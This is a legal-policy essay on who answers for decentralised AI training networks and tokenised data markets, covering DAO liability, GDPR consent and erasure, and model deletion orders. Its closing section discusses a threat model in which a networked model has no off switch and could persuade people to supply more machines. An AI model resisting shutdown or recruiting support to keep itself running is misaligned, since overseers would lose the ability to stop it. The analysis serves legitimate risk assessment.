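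The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under a statute that lets it block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. A lower court upheld the sanctions. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, that court considered the contracts to be property and thought the DAO had an interest in them because they earned it revenue. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) gives the court's reasoning that nobody can own the immutable contracts or exclude others from using them. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that even their creators cannot. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

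The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it interprets one word in one sanctions law and covers only contracts that nobody can change. Its reasoning doesn't protect the invented network's contracts, because whoever holds the upgrade keys can change them and shut people out. It protects the network's GPUs even less, because their owners can exclude anyone they choose.

It also did not protect Tornado Cash's developers. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, over the operation of the whole service, including the website people used to access it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought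 a second trial on the two undecided charges.

The verdict's value as a precedent is uncertain. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised services that never hold users' money. A later administration could change that policy.

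### Three tests of control

Financial regulators have also tried to define in advance who is responsible for a decentralised service. The most influential test comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its 2021 guidance, creators, owners and operators are responsible if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over a service, even one that appears decentralised. Signs of this include profiting from the service and being able to change its settings. The software has no duties under the guidance, and owning governance tokens creates duties only if the owner has real influence.

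Recital 22 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) similarly covers services that people provide or control "directly or indirectly", even if part of the work is decentralised. But it explicitly excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not an operative rule, and MiCA does not define "fully decentralised".

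The US Congress has attempted more exact definitions in the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets. The version that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 would protect "non-controlling" developers, who have no power to move users' money on their own, from rules for money transmitters. It would also treat people who vote in a decentralised governance system as separate persons, unless they are under common control or have agreed to act in concert.

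The Clarity Act is not law. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that a vote to advance it failed 49 to 50 on 15 September, short of the 60 votes needed. EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reports that on 1 December two House Democrats raised the possibility of a new version in 2027.

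None of these tests applies to AI training, but they would give different answers if legislators borrowed them:

| Party in the invented network | FATF's test | MiCA's test | Clarity Act's test (House version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundation with the upgrade keys** | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible, because it can act alone |
| **Software company with no keys** | Probably not, unless it still profits from or steers the network | Not responsible if it only published code | Protected |
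| **Validators** | Responsible if their scores decide the outcome | Probably intermediaries | Protected if no validator can decide alone |
| **Small token holder** | Not responsible | Not responsible | Protected |
| **Large token holder who can swing votes** | Probably responsible | Possibly, through indirect control | Protected unless acting in concert with others |

The Clarity Act's wording gives developers more certainty than FATF's test, but it is also easier to design around. If three people hold the keys and any two can use them, as on Bittensor, none of them can act alone, so a regulator would have to prove that they acted together. FATF's test would easily cover all three, but a programmer might not know whether their influence was "sufficient" until a prosecutor decided.

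The Clarity Act also measures control over users' money, which has no direct equivalent in a training network. An AI version would have to specify what the person controls. The most useful powers to name would be choosing which updates enter the model, paying for the training run and publishing the weights.

### The argument for AI networks

A regulator who wants to use these precedents against a training network needs four premises:

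1. Someone can change or stop the system.
2. An authority can find out who that person is.
3. A court has power over them.
4. They are able to do what the law requires.

If all four are true, using tokens and smart contracts should not excuse a person from a duty that a company would have. But the duty must already exist in law. Ooki DAO broke rules that already applied to any exchange, and an AI regulator would likewise need a statute that defines "developer" to include a member of the network.

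#### Software that nobody can alter

The invented network's foundation could destroy its upgrade keys. An order to rewrite the contracts would then be useless, as it would have been for Tornado Cash's mixing contracts.

Immutable code is less of an obstacle to regulating AI training than to regulating finance. Tornado Cash's contracts could mix money without anyone's help, because a blockchain can move tokens by itself. A training run needs GPU owners and validators to keep working in every round, so a court could order those within its reach to stop, even if nobody could change the payment formula.

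The premise fails once strangers have downloaded the model, so a duty based on control has to apply before publication.

A rule based on control also rewards founders for destroying their keys, after which they cannot repair a fault or respond to an emergency. One answer is to hold people responsible for launching something they will be unable to stop. A Dutch court came close to this in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. It held him responsible because the service worked as he and his colleagues had designed it. Pertsev appealed.

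#### Anonymous members

A pseudonymous proposer may be impossible to find, and a court can't fine someone it can identify only by a wallet address. Regulators have partly got around this problem. The CFTC could sue Ooki DAO without naming its members, and the court let the agency deliver the legal papers through the DAO's online chat box and discussion forum, as Winston & Strawn describe.

Investigators can sometimes identify an operator from blockchain records. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. That investigation concerned one operator and a serious crime. An agency is unlikely to put as much effort into tracing hundreds of token holders over a missing transparency report.

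The more serious difficulty is that people who hide are more likely to escape liability. The venture firms in the Lido case were easy to sue because they had announced their investments. In the invented network, a regulator would find the foundation's staff and any well-known investors first, and might never find a proposer who had planned to stay anonymous. This is unfair to the people who were open, and it gives the founders of the next network a reason to hide. The premise still holds, because the foundation can stop paying for the run whether or not anyone knows who proposed it.

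#### Courts and borders

A court needs a connection between the defendant and the court's territory. The judge in the Ooki case found a sufficient connection because the service was open to Americans, token holders had voted from the United States, and the founders had promoted it on Twitter while they were there. The statute let the CFTC count contacts with the whole country rather than with California alone. A state enforcing its own AI law would have to show a connection with that state, which is harder.

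A court can lack jurisdiction even over a named founder. In the bZx case, the judge found it plausible that co-founder Tom Bean was a partner but dismissed the claims against him for lack of personal jurisdiction. The victims could still try to sue him elsewhere.

Winning a judgment is also easier than enforcing it abroad. If the hypothetical network's foundation is in Switzerland, an American regulator may need help from a Swiss court, and nobody can seize the token treasury without its keys. The regulator could act more quickly against companies at home, as the CFTC did with Ooki's website. For a training network, the better targets would be the companies that store the updates or host the weights.

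No court has jurisdiction over everyone in a network whose GPU owners are in 40 countries. Regulation can still reach the network if one court has jurisdiction over someone important to it, so the outcome depends heavily on where the network's foundation and storage company are.

#### Duties that members can't perform

The foundation can stop payments, commission safety tests and answer a regulator's letters, and a validator can refuse to score updates. A person with 0.1% of the tokens can do none of these things. They can vote for a safety test, but if everyone else votes against it, partnership law could still make them liable for the consequences.

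Goldman objects in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that people who buy tokens later may take on potentially limitless liability. Suppose a hospital wins $20 million from the invented network and the treasury holds $5 million. The hospital could pursue one investment fund with 4% of the tokens for the remaining $15 million, which is 25 times the fund's proportionate share of $600,000. The fund could try to recover the difference from the other holders, but many are anonymous.

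Supporters of joint liability can reply that it protects the victim, who had even less say in the project than the smallest token holder, and that it encourages partners to supervise one another. These are good reasons to make a large, active investor pay, but weak ones for ruining someone who received a few tokens for lending a gaming card and never voted. Chhabria's focus on participation is better than a rule covering every holder, though it needs exceptions for trivial participation and for votes against the project.

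A software company can comply with an order to stop publishing its code, but in the United States the order might violate the company's right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If that reasoning applies to training software, a licence requirement for publishing it would be difficult to defend.

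Free speech is a much weaker defence for operating a service. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Paying GPU owners and scoring their work are even further from publishing an idea. Whether free speech protects model weights is unsettled. Weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which no person can read, so they express less than source code, but researchers do publish them to share their findings.

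### Legal wrappers

Members can avoid most of the unfairness of joint liability by giving the DAO a legal form, which lawyers call a wrapper. Goldman also suggests this step. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions two American options, Wyoming's law on DAO limited liability companies and Utah's DAO Act. Both let a DAO register as an entity responsible for its own debts.

Wyoming added another option in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. The association can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It cannot pay dividends, but it can earn money for its purpose and pay members reasonable amounts for their work. After the Lido decision, Jennings urged DAOs to adopt this form.

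A DUNA would suit the invented network fairly well, because the network has enough participants, gives its model away and pays GPU owners for a service. But token holders could not vote themselves a share of the treasury.

Regulators would benefit too, because a registered or recognised entity can appoint a representative, sign an audit contract and receive a court order. Victims, however, would bear any losses the entity couldn't pay. If a DUNA has $5 million and causes $20 million of harm, its members would not have to cover the remaining $15 million, just as shareholders of an ordinary company would not. Compulsory insurance could cover some of it.

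A legal wrapper does not protect people from liability for their own misconduct. For example, a foundation director who hides a dangerous test result can still be personally liable. Courts outside the United States may also decline to recognise a Wyoming association, which would again expose its members to liability under local partnership law.

### Fines and damages in the invented network

Breaking a regulation and causing harm lead to different kinds of liability. A regulator can fine the foundation for failing to notify the European Commission of the large run without proving that anyone was harmed. It needs to prove only that the foundation had a duty to notify the Commission and did not do so. The statute normally caps the fine.

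Under California's negligence rules, a victim must also prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. There is no general cap on damages.

Suppose a criminal uses a decentralised network's large model to break into a hospital's computers. If patients are injured because equipment fails, the ordinary duty to avoid causing harm applies. If the hospital only loses money, California courts usually require a "special relationship" between the parties. In the bZx case, the judge found one because the victims were customers whom the service had promised to keep safe. The hospital never dealt with the network, so its claim for lost income would be much weaker.

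The foundation would also argue that the criminal caused the harm, but that defence is not always enough. The bZx victims lost their money to a hacker, but three earlier hacks had made another one foreseeable. The hospital would have a much stronger case if the foundation had released the model despite tests showing that it was good at breaking into hospital computer systems.

An injured person may have an easier route to compensation in the EU, where a revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it would help the patients more than the hospital. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supply is not a commercial activity,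 and the network's token payments make that exemption doubtful.

The table assumes that the network has no wrapper and that a court has power over each party.

| Party | Breach of an AI regulation | Harm caused by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Foundation** | Most likely to be liable, because it controls the money and can comply | Most likely defendant, especially if it released the model after a warning |
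| **Proposer** | Liable if the statute covers whoever starts a run | Liable if they chose a dangerous design or data carelessly |
| **Token holders** | The DAO could be fined as an association; individuals are less likely targets | Active holders could owe the full amount if the DAO is a partnership |
| **Validators** | Liable only if a statute gives them a duty, or if they ignore an order to stop | Unlikely, unless they knowingly accepted sabotaged work |
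| **Software company** | Unlikely for publishing code alone | Unlikely, unless it also helped to run the project |
| **GPU owners** | Unlikely | Unlikely as suppliers; possible as token holders |
| **Host of the weights** | Liable if it ignores a valid order to remove them | Unlikely before it learns of the danger |

Whether token holders are liable depends on whether the network is a business for profit. Ooki and Lido charged fees, whereas the hypothetical network gives its product away. If its token holders cannot pay themselves from the treasury, a court might see a nonprofit association, whose members are not liable under California law merely for belonging to it. If they can pay themselves, or if the network gives its product away to raise the token's price, a partnership becomes more plausible.

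The GPU owners face a risthat ordinary suppliers do not. The foundation pays them in tokens that carry votes, so every owner who keeps the tokens becomes a member of the DAO. That alone could make them partners under the reasoning in the bZx case, though they would be safer under the reasoning in the Lido case if they did not vote. An owner who wants to remain only a supplier can sell the tokens as soon as they receive them, or ask the foundation to pay in a currency that carries no vote.

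## Data exchanges that sell access through tokens

The invented network buys part of its training data on a data exchange, and the people the data describes may never learn who has it. Among such exchanges, Ocean Protocol sells access to datasets that somebody already holds, while Vana lets people pool data about themselves and share the earnings.

### How Ocean sells access

Ocean Protocol's *Tools for the Web3 Data Economy* (2022) compares the system to the music business. A "data NFT" is like a master tape: a unique token that represents the copyright or other exclusive rights in a dataset. A "datatoken" is like a CD, one of many identical tokens that each carry a licence to use the data. A sale has four steps:

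1. The publisher keeps the dataset on a home server, in a cloud account or anywhere else with a web address, and creates both tokens on the blockchain.
2. Ocean's software encrypts the web address and stores it on the blockchain.
3. The buyer obtains one datatoken, usually by paying in the network's currency, OCEAN, and sends it to the publisher's wallet.
4. A program called Ocean Provider decrypts the address and delivers the data.

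The licence can be permanent, last for a set period or cover a single use. The blockchain prevents anyone from spending the same datatoken twice, but it can't stop a buyer from copying a file they have downloaded.

Ocean's remedy is "Compute-to-Data", in which the buyer pays to run a program on data that stays with its holder. The holder decides which programs to trust. A program that calculates an average reveals little about any individual, but a trained model may have memorised some of the records. Ocean suggests letting the buyer take a model away if the risk of a leak is low, as it might be with a simple statistical model or a small neural network. A model with 70 billion parameters doesn't fit either description, and the invented network lets anyone download its models.

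Compute-to-Data also conflicts with the way training networks check work. A hospital could join the invented network as a GPU owner and train on its own records, since owners share only updates. But a validator that works like Gauntlet tests each update on the data assigned to that owner, so the hospital would have to show the validator its records or get the scoring rules changed. The network would probably buy data it can download instead.

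### How Vana pools personal data

Vana's *The First Open Protocol for AI Data Sovereignty* (2024) explains how a pool, which it calls a DataDAO, works:

1. A member exports their data from a platform such as Reddit, using their legal right to a copy, and encrypts it.
2. The pool's software checks that the data is genuine and scores its quality. It does this in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's operator.
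3. The member receives the pool's own tokens in proportion to the score.
4. A buyer makes an offer, perhaps to test a tenth of the data before paying for the rest, and the token holders decide whether to accept.
5. If they accept, the buyer uses VANA, the network's currency, to buy some of the pool's tokens, and then destroys them.

Destroying tokens pays most members only indirectly. Suppose a pool has a million tokens worth $1 each, and a buyer purchases and destroys 50,000 of them. The sellers receive $50,000. If the market still values the whole pool at $1 million, each remaining token is worth about $1.05. The other members get money only when they sell, and the price may have fallen by then.

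People can also trade the tokens, which carry votes, so an investor who never contributed data can buy a say in what happens to other people's records.

An upgrade in September 2026 gave individuals more control. Vana now records a "grant" for each permission, stating who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long. An app can also request a computed answer, such as how well someone slept last week, without receiving the underlying records. Pools still exist under the name "Data Collectives", including AsteriskDAO, which collects women's health data, and Intra, which collects data from wearable devices.

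Reliable usage figures are scarce. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) counts 6,826 datatoken transactions on Ocean between May 2022 and June 2025, or about six a day. Ocean runs on several blockchains, so the count may be incomplete, but it suggests a very small market. Vana reports 1.5 million users and more than 20 million transactions, but does not separate data sales from other activity. In summer 2026, 18,000 people brought their own data to a Vana app contest over three weeks, which gives a better idea of active use.

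### What goes on the blockchain

Neither project stores the data itself on the blockchain. Vana's encrypted files can be stored on outside services such as Google Drive, according to *Class DataController*, a page of Vana's programming documentation.

| Record | Ocean | Vana |
|---|---|---|
| **The data** | Off the chain, wherever the publisher keeps it | Off the chain, encrypted, on a personal server or in outside storage |
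| **Description of the data** | On the chain, encrypted | On the chain |
| **Sales and permissions** | On the chain, as datatoken transfers | On the chain, including each grant and revocation |
| **Wallet addresses** | On the chain | On the chain |
| **Decryption keys** | Off the chain, with whoever runs Ocean Provider | Off the chain, split among several holders |

Vana splits each key so that no holder can decrypt anything alone. Vana acknowledges that this protection fails if enough of the holders collude.

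The entries on the chain can be sensitive even without the underlying records. If records were contributed from a wallet to a pool for diabetics, the wallet's owner probably has diabetes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as data that states it.

### The case for paying people for their data

Platforms already sell their users' data to AI companies, for hundreds of millions of dollars by Vana's account, and the users get nothing. A data pool asks people first, gives them a share, and can bargain for them. A drug company might ignore one patient with a rare disease but would have good reason to negotiate with a thousand.

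The Defiant's *From Data Silos to Data Sovereignty* reports that early members of a Reddit data pool on Vana made as much as $300 to $400. MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* describes a more ambitious arrangement that rewards contributors each time someone uses a model trained on their data.

A grant can also be better evidence of consent than a ticked box on a website, because it specifies the recipient, the purpose and the end date. But these advantages mostly apply before the recipient has the data. Revoking a grant on Vana blocks the next request but does not recall data the recipient has already decrypted.

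Paying people for their data can weaken their consent as well as strengthen it, because someone short of money may sell their medical history for very little. Many records also describe people who never consented, such as the other person in a conversation or the siblings of someone who took a genetic test.

### A pool of 10,000 health records

Suppose 10,000 people (4,000 in the EU, 5,000 in the United States and 1,000 in Brazil) pool their medical records. A small company runs the pool, replaces each name with a code and keeps the list that matches codes to names. The token holders accept an offer of $200,000, or $20 per member, from an anonymous wallet. Its owner, who proposed the invented network's small run, downloads the records and adds them to the training data, and the network publishes the model.

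The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the European members if the company offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Using health data requires explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. Consent must be specific and informed, which is hard when the members don't know the buyer's identity, country or plans. Each person must also consent for themselves, so a majority vote cannot replace individual consent. Vana's individual grants fit this rule much better than its original voting system did.

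The company must also have a legal basis for sending data outside the EU. It might normally use a standard contract that binds the recipient to European safeguards, but such a contract gives little protection if nobody knows who signed it.

The American members have less protection. The US medical privacy law, HIPAA, mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually stops applying once patients send their records to a pool. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act forbids selling a consumer's health data without a signed authorisation that names the buyer, so a sale to an anonymous wallet could not comply.

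### Who answers for the data

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data. Several parties can be joint controllers if they make those decisions together. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance for blockchains, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines consider what each participant actually does and how the network makes decisions.

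| Party | What it decides | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| **Company running the pool** | What to collect, how to store it and how to offer it for sale | Controller |
| **Token holders who vote** | Who may buy the data, and for what purpose | Possibly joint controllers |
| **Foundation behind the exchange** | How the system records permissions | Possibly a joint controller of those records |
| **Operators of the blockchain's computers** | Usually just whether a transaction meets technical rules | Usually not controllers |
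| **Buyer** | What to do with its copy | Controller of that copy |

Vana's foundation is in a similar position to IAB Europe, an advertising trade body that wrote the rules for recording web users' consent choices. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that such a body can be a joint controller of those records even without direct access to them, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers later do with the data. By that reasoning, the foundation might have to answer for the design of its consent records, but not for every model a buyer trains.

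A marketplace website may have more duties. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice considered a fake advertisement about a woman that an anonymous user had posted on a classifieds site. It held that the site's operator was a controller and had to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them, and to verify that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If the same rule applied to data exchanges, a marketplace could not list health records for an anonymous seller and wait for complaints.

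Ocean's marketplace relies on complaints to identify stolen or sensitive data. After a takedown request, its operator can put a dataset "in purgatory", which restricts what users can do with it on that marketplace. But the tokens remain on the blockchain, and another website can still offer the dataset.

Responsibility is less clear for the blockchain's operators. The EDPB says that those who only check transactions against technical rules might not be controllers, but those who agree to change the rules for their own purposes might be. It "strongly encourages" them to form a legal entity, which would then be the controller. Few will want to, because regulators could fine that entity, and the guidelines do not require it. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected proposals that decentralisation should exempt some public blockchains.

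Each joint controller can owe an injured person full compensation, as a partner in a DAO might. A token holder who votes to sell other people's medical records takes more legal risk than one who only contributes their own.

### Whether coded records are still personal data

The company might argue that records without names are not personal data. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes.

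Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports the court's ruling that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the duty to tell people about recipients of their data applies when the organisation collects it, and the SRB could identify everyone at that point. The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also matters for the GDPR because both laws define personal data in the same way.

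The records in the health pool are plainly personal data for the company, which has the list of names. Whether they are personal data for the buyer depends on what other information the buyer has. A medical history with a birth date, a postcode and three hospital visits may fit only one person, and an insurer with its own files could probably work out who. Since the company doesn't know whether the buyer's wallet belongs to a student or an insurer, it can't safely assume the buyer is unable to identify anyone.

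The ruling helps a buyer more if they can show that identifying people is unrealistic. It could also mean that a wallet address is personal data for a crypto exchange that knows who owns it, but not for a stranger. The EDPB refused to exclude wallet addresses from the definition of personal data, and treats them as personal data whenever someone can link them to an identifiable person.

The definition may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws that would write a version of this relative test into the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Court was interpreting the existing definition, so its test would survive either way.

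### Taking consent back

Suppose one of the European members, Ana, withdraws her consent a month after the sale. The company can delete her record and her name from its list, but the other traces of her data are harder to remove.

The blockchain still shows that Ana's wallet joined the pool. The EDPB accepts that deleting an entry may be impracticable, but insists that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". Its solution is to design the system so that erasing information kept elsewhere makes the entry anonymous. This might work if Ana used a new wallet only for the pool and the company erases the only link between that wallet and her name. But if she used the same wallet at a crypto exchange that checked her passport, the exchange can still identify her.

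Encryption does not solve the problem of erasing personal data from a blockchain. Ocean says it encrypts dataset descriptions to comply with the right to erasure, and destroying the key does make them unreadable. But the EDPB still considers encrypted personal data to be personal data, partly because someone may eventually break the encryption, and advises against putting it on a blockchain at all. Ocean's marketplaces also keep readable copies of the descriptions, which they would have to delete separately.

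The EDPB prefers a cryptographic commitment, a number stored on the blockchain that proves a record existed without revealing its contents. Once the holder deletes the record and the secret needed to match the number to the record, the number that remains is useless.

Vana says that it records all consent on the blockchain, which raises a more basic problem. The EDPB recommends against relying on consent where people must make blockchain transactions and the system has no way to delete their personal data. A permanent proof of Ana's consent could therefore make it harder for the company to rely on that consent.

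**The buyer's copy.** The company must tell recipients that it has erased the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It could send a message to the buyer's wallet, but the buyer may have abandoned it after the purchase. If the company had used Compute-to-Data, the buyer would have had no copy to delete.

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so if Ana's consent was valid, training that finished before she withdrew it was lawful. Whether the trained model still falls under the GDPR depends on how likely it is that people can extract personal data from it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if that likelihood is insignificant. The right to erasure does not apply to an anonymous model.

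If someone can prompt the model to recite Ana's record, the right applies, but her record is hard to remove because training spreads the effect of each text across the whole model. The dependable method is to retrain the model without her data, which could mean repeating the entire small run. If 1% of the pool's members withdrew each year, the developer would face 100 such requests annually. "Machine unlearning" methods adjust the existing model and need far less computing, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

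### Europe's rules for data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates businesses that connect people who have data with people who want to use it. It also covers data cooperatives, whose members negotiate together over the use of their data, and a Vana pool looks very much like one.

An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts and appoint a legal representative if it is outside the EU. It cannot use the data for its own purposes. It must run the service through a separate legal entity and have procedures to prevent fraud or abuse by people seeking access. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests and advise them on the intended uses of their data before they consent.

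The health pool would struggle with several of these duties. A company that knows nothing about a buyer can do little to prevent abuse or explain the buyer's plans. If the company also holds the pool's tokens, it profits from every sale, including those that a loyal adviser would tell members to refuse. The Act excludes businesses that add substantial value to data and license the result without connecting the data's suppliers to its users, so the company might clean the records, sell them as its own product and argue that it is exempt. That argument would be weak for a pool that asks its members to approve each buyer.

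These rules may soon become weaker. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* explains that the Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its contents into other laws, mainly the Data Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* adds that voluntary registration would replace notification, and only registered intermediaries could use an official EU label. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that this could reduce the label to a formality.

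A label could help an honest pool attract members, but a pool that sells to anonymous wallets would not register. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament proposed new rules on intermediaries in June. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, and the present rules apply until it takes effect.

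The Omnibus could also affect the exchanges' business by giving developers less reason to pay a pool for permission to use data. The Commission's proposal would make it easier for developers to train on personal data without consent, by relying on their "legitimate interest" instead. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb accuses the member states of "creating massive loopholes for AI".

### Selling Americans' data abroad

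Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk sales of sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies with close ties to them. The rule binds "US persons", which includes American companies, and covers licensing access to data as well as selling it. It applies even if the data is encrypted or has had names removed.

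The rule applies only above certain quantities:

| Type of data | Covered if it concerns more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data, including genetic test results | 100 Americans |
| Precise location data | 1,000 American devices |
| Health data | 10,000 Americans |

The rule covers ordinary medical records only if they come from more than 10,000 Americans. The health pool has 10,000 members, 5,000 of them American, so its records fall below the limit and would do so even if every member were American. But if 101 of the Americans included genetic test results, the rule would cover those results. The department also adds up sales between the same two parties over 12 months, but an anonymous buyer could avoid this by using a new wallet for each purchase.

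An American company that sells data covered by the rule takes a legal risk when it sells to an unidentified wallet. It breaks the rule if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the buyer was in one of the six countries. Even a sale to a buyer elsewhere requires a contract that forbids resale to those countries, and the company must report any breach it learns of. The rule mostly doesn't bind a Portuguese company, even if it sells the same data about Americans.

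The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from supplying any amount of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. It applies to brokers who did not collect the data directly from the people concerned, and it exempts transfers made at a person's own request. Both limits could protect a pool that gets its records from consenting members, but not a buyer who resells those records.

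### Disclosing what a model learned from

Ana might want to know whether the finished model learned from her record. Two disclosure laws would give her clues but no answer.

The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training data, and the European Commission's template for it, published in July 2025, uses broad categories such as public datasets, licensed data, text collected from websites and synthetic data. A provider that bought a private dataset can describe it in general terms, perhaps as "medical records from a commercial source", unless the dataset is already publicly known.

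California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires more detail. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a summary of the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether the data includes personal information. The law has no compute threshold, so it could cover even the small run. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for the public, which could include both the invented network's foundation and its software company. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

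A token exchange could make these disclosures easier to check. An ordinary data licence is a private contract, but a purchase on Ocean or Vana leaves a public record. If developers had to list the wallets they used to buy data, anyone could compare their summaries with the blockchain. This would expose omitted purchases if the developer had listed every wallet, but it would not prove that the developer had trained on the data.

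### Ordering the deletion of a model

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model as well as the data behind it, so that it can't keep the benefit of breaking the law. American lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has used it several times:

- In 2021 it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' photos after misleading them about the feature.
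- In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face-recognition images and the models derived from them, and to tell others who had received the images to do the same.

European authorities have similar powers. *Opinion 28/2024* says they may order the erasure of unlawfully used data or, if necessary, of the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate.

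Proportionality would be a serious obstacle to ordering the destruction of the invented network's model. If each medical record contains 5,000 word-fragments, the pool supplied 50 million of the 1.2 trillion used to train a 70-billion-parameter model in the small run, or about 0.004%. The foundation could argue that destroying the whole model would be excessive and offer to filter its answers instead. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove a filter, so the argument is weaker for an open-weight model than for one that a company keeps on its own servers. An order to withdraw the model would be easier to justify if it could reproduce patients' records.

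Such an order could bind the foundation and the hosting company, but like any order to withdraw the model, it could not affect copies other people had already saved. The FTC's orders were more practical because the companies controlled the models they had to destroy.

An order could still discourage people from using the remaining copies. The EDPB expects organisations that deploy someone else's model to check whether its developer obtained the data lawfully, so a hospital or bank in the EU would be foolish to use a model that a regulator had publicly ordered its developer to delete. But someone running it at home would have little reason to stop, and the order could prompt criminals who want patients' records to look for a copy.

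## Whether regulators should try to reach these networks

No court order can recall copies of a model that people have already saved. Some people therefore think regulators should leave permissionless networks alone, and others think regulators should act early, while somebody can still stop the training. The choice depends largely on how dangerous the networks are compared with models anyone can already download.

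### A model with no off switch

If a company's model became dangerous, a few people could cut the power to its servers, but a model spread across a network would keep running as long as the machines still online could together hold one complete copy. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls this the "core risk" of the approach. Long works at Pluralis, which builds such networks, and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk.

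Income from the model would give GPU owners a reason to keep it running. Suppose customers pay the invented network's 300 owners $1 million a month to use its model, or about $3,300 each. If half the owners switch off their machines because they think the model is dangerous, the rest can earn about $6,700 each by serving the same customers. The higher income would also attract new owners. Long adds that a model able to influence people could persuade them to contribute more machines.

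Long suggests an emergency remedy in which opponents join the network and send bad updates to ruin the training run. They would lose any deposits the network required. This works only if the network checks too little of its participants' work to keep the saboteurs out, and it wouldn't stop a model that had already been trained. If checking were nearly perfect, Long thinks the only option left might be to physically disrupt communications.

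Neither of the 2026 runs had reached this point, because both relied on central services that a court could order to stop. The no-off problem is a good reason to require a way to stop networks that train much more capable models, but a weak reason to restrict existing networks.

### Whether decentralisation lowers the risk

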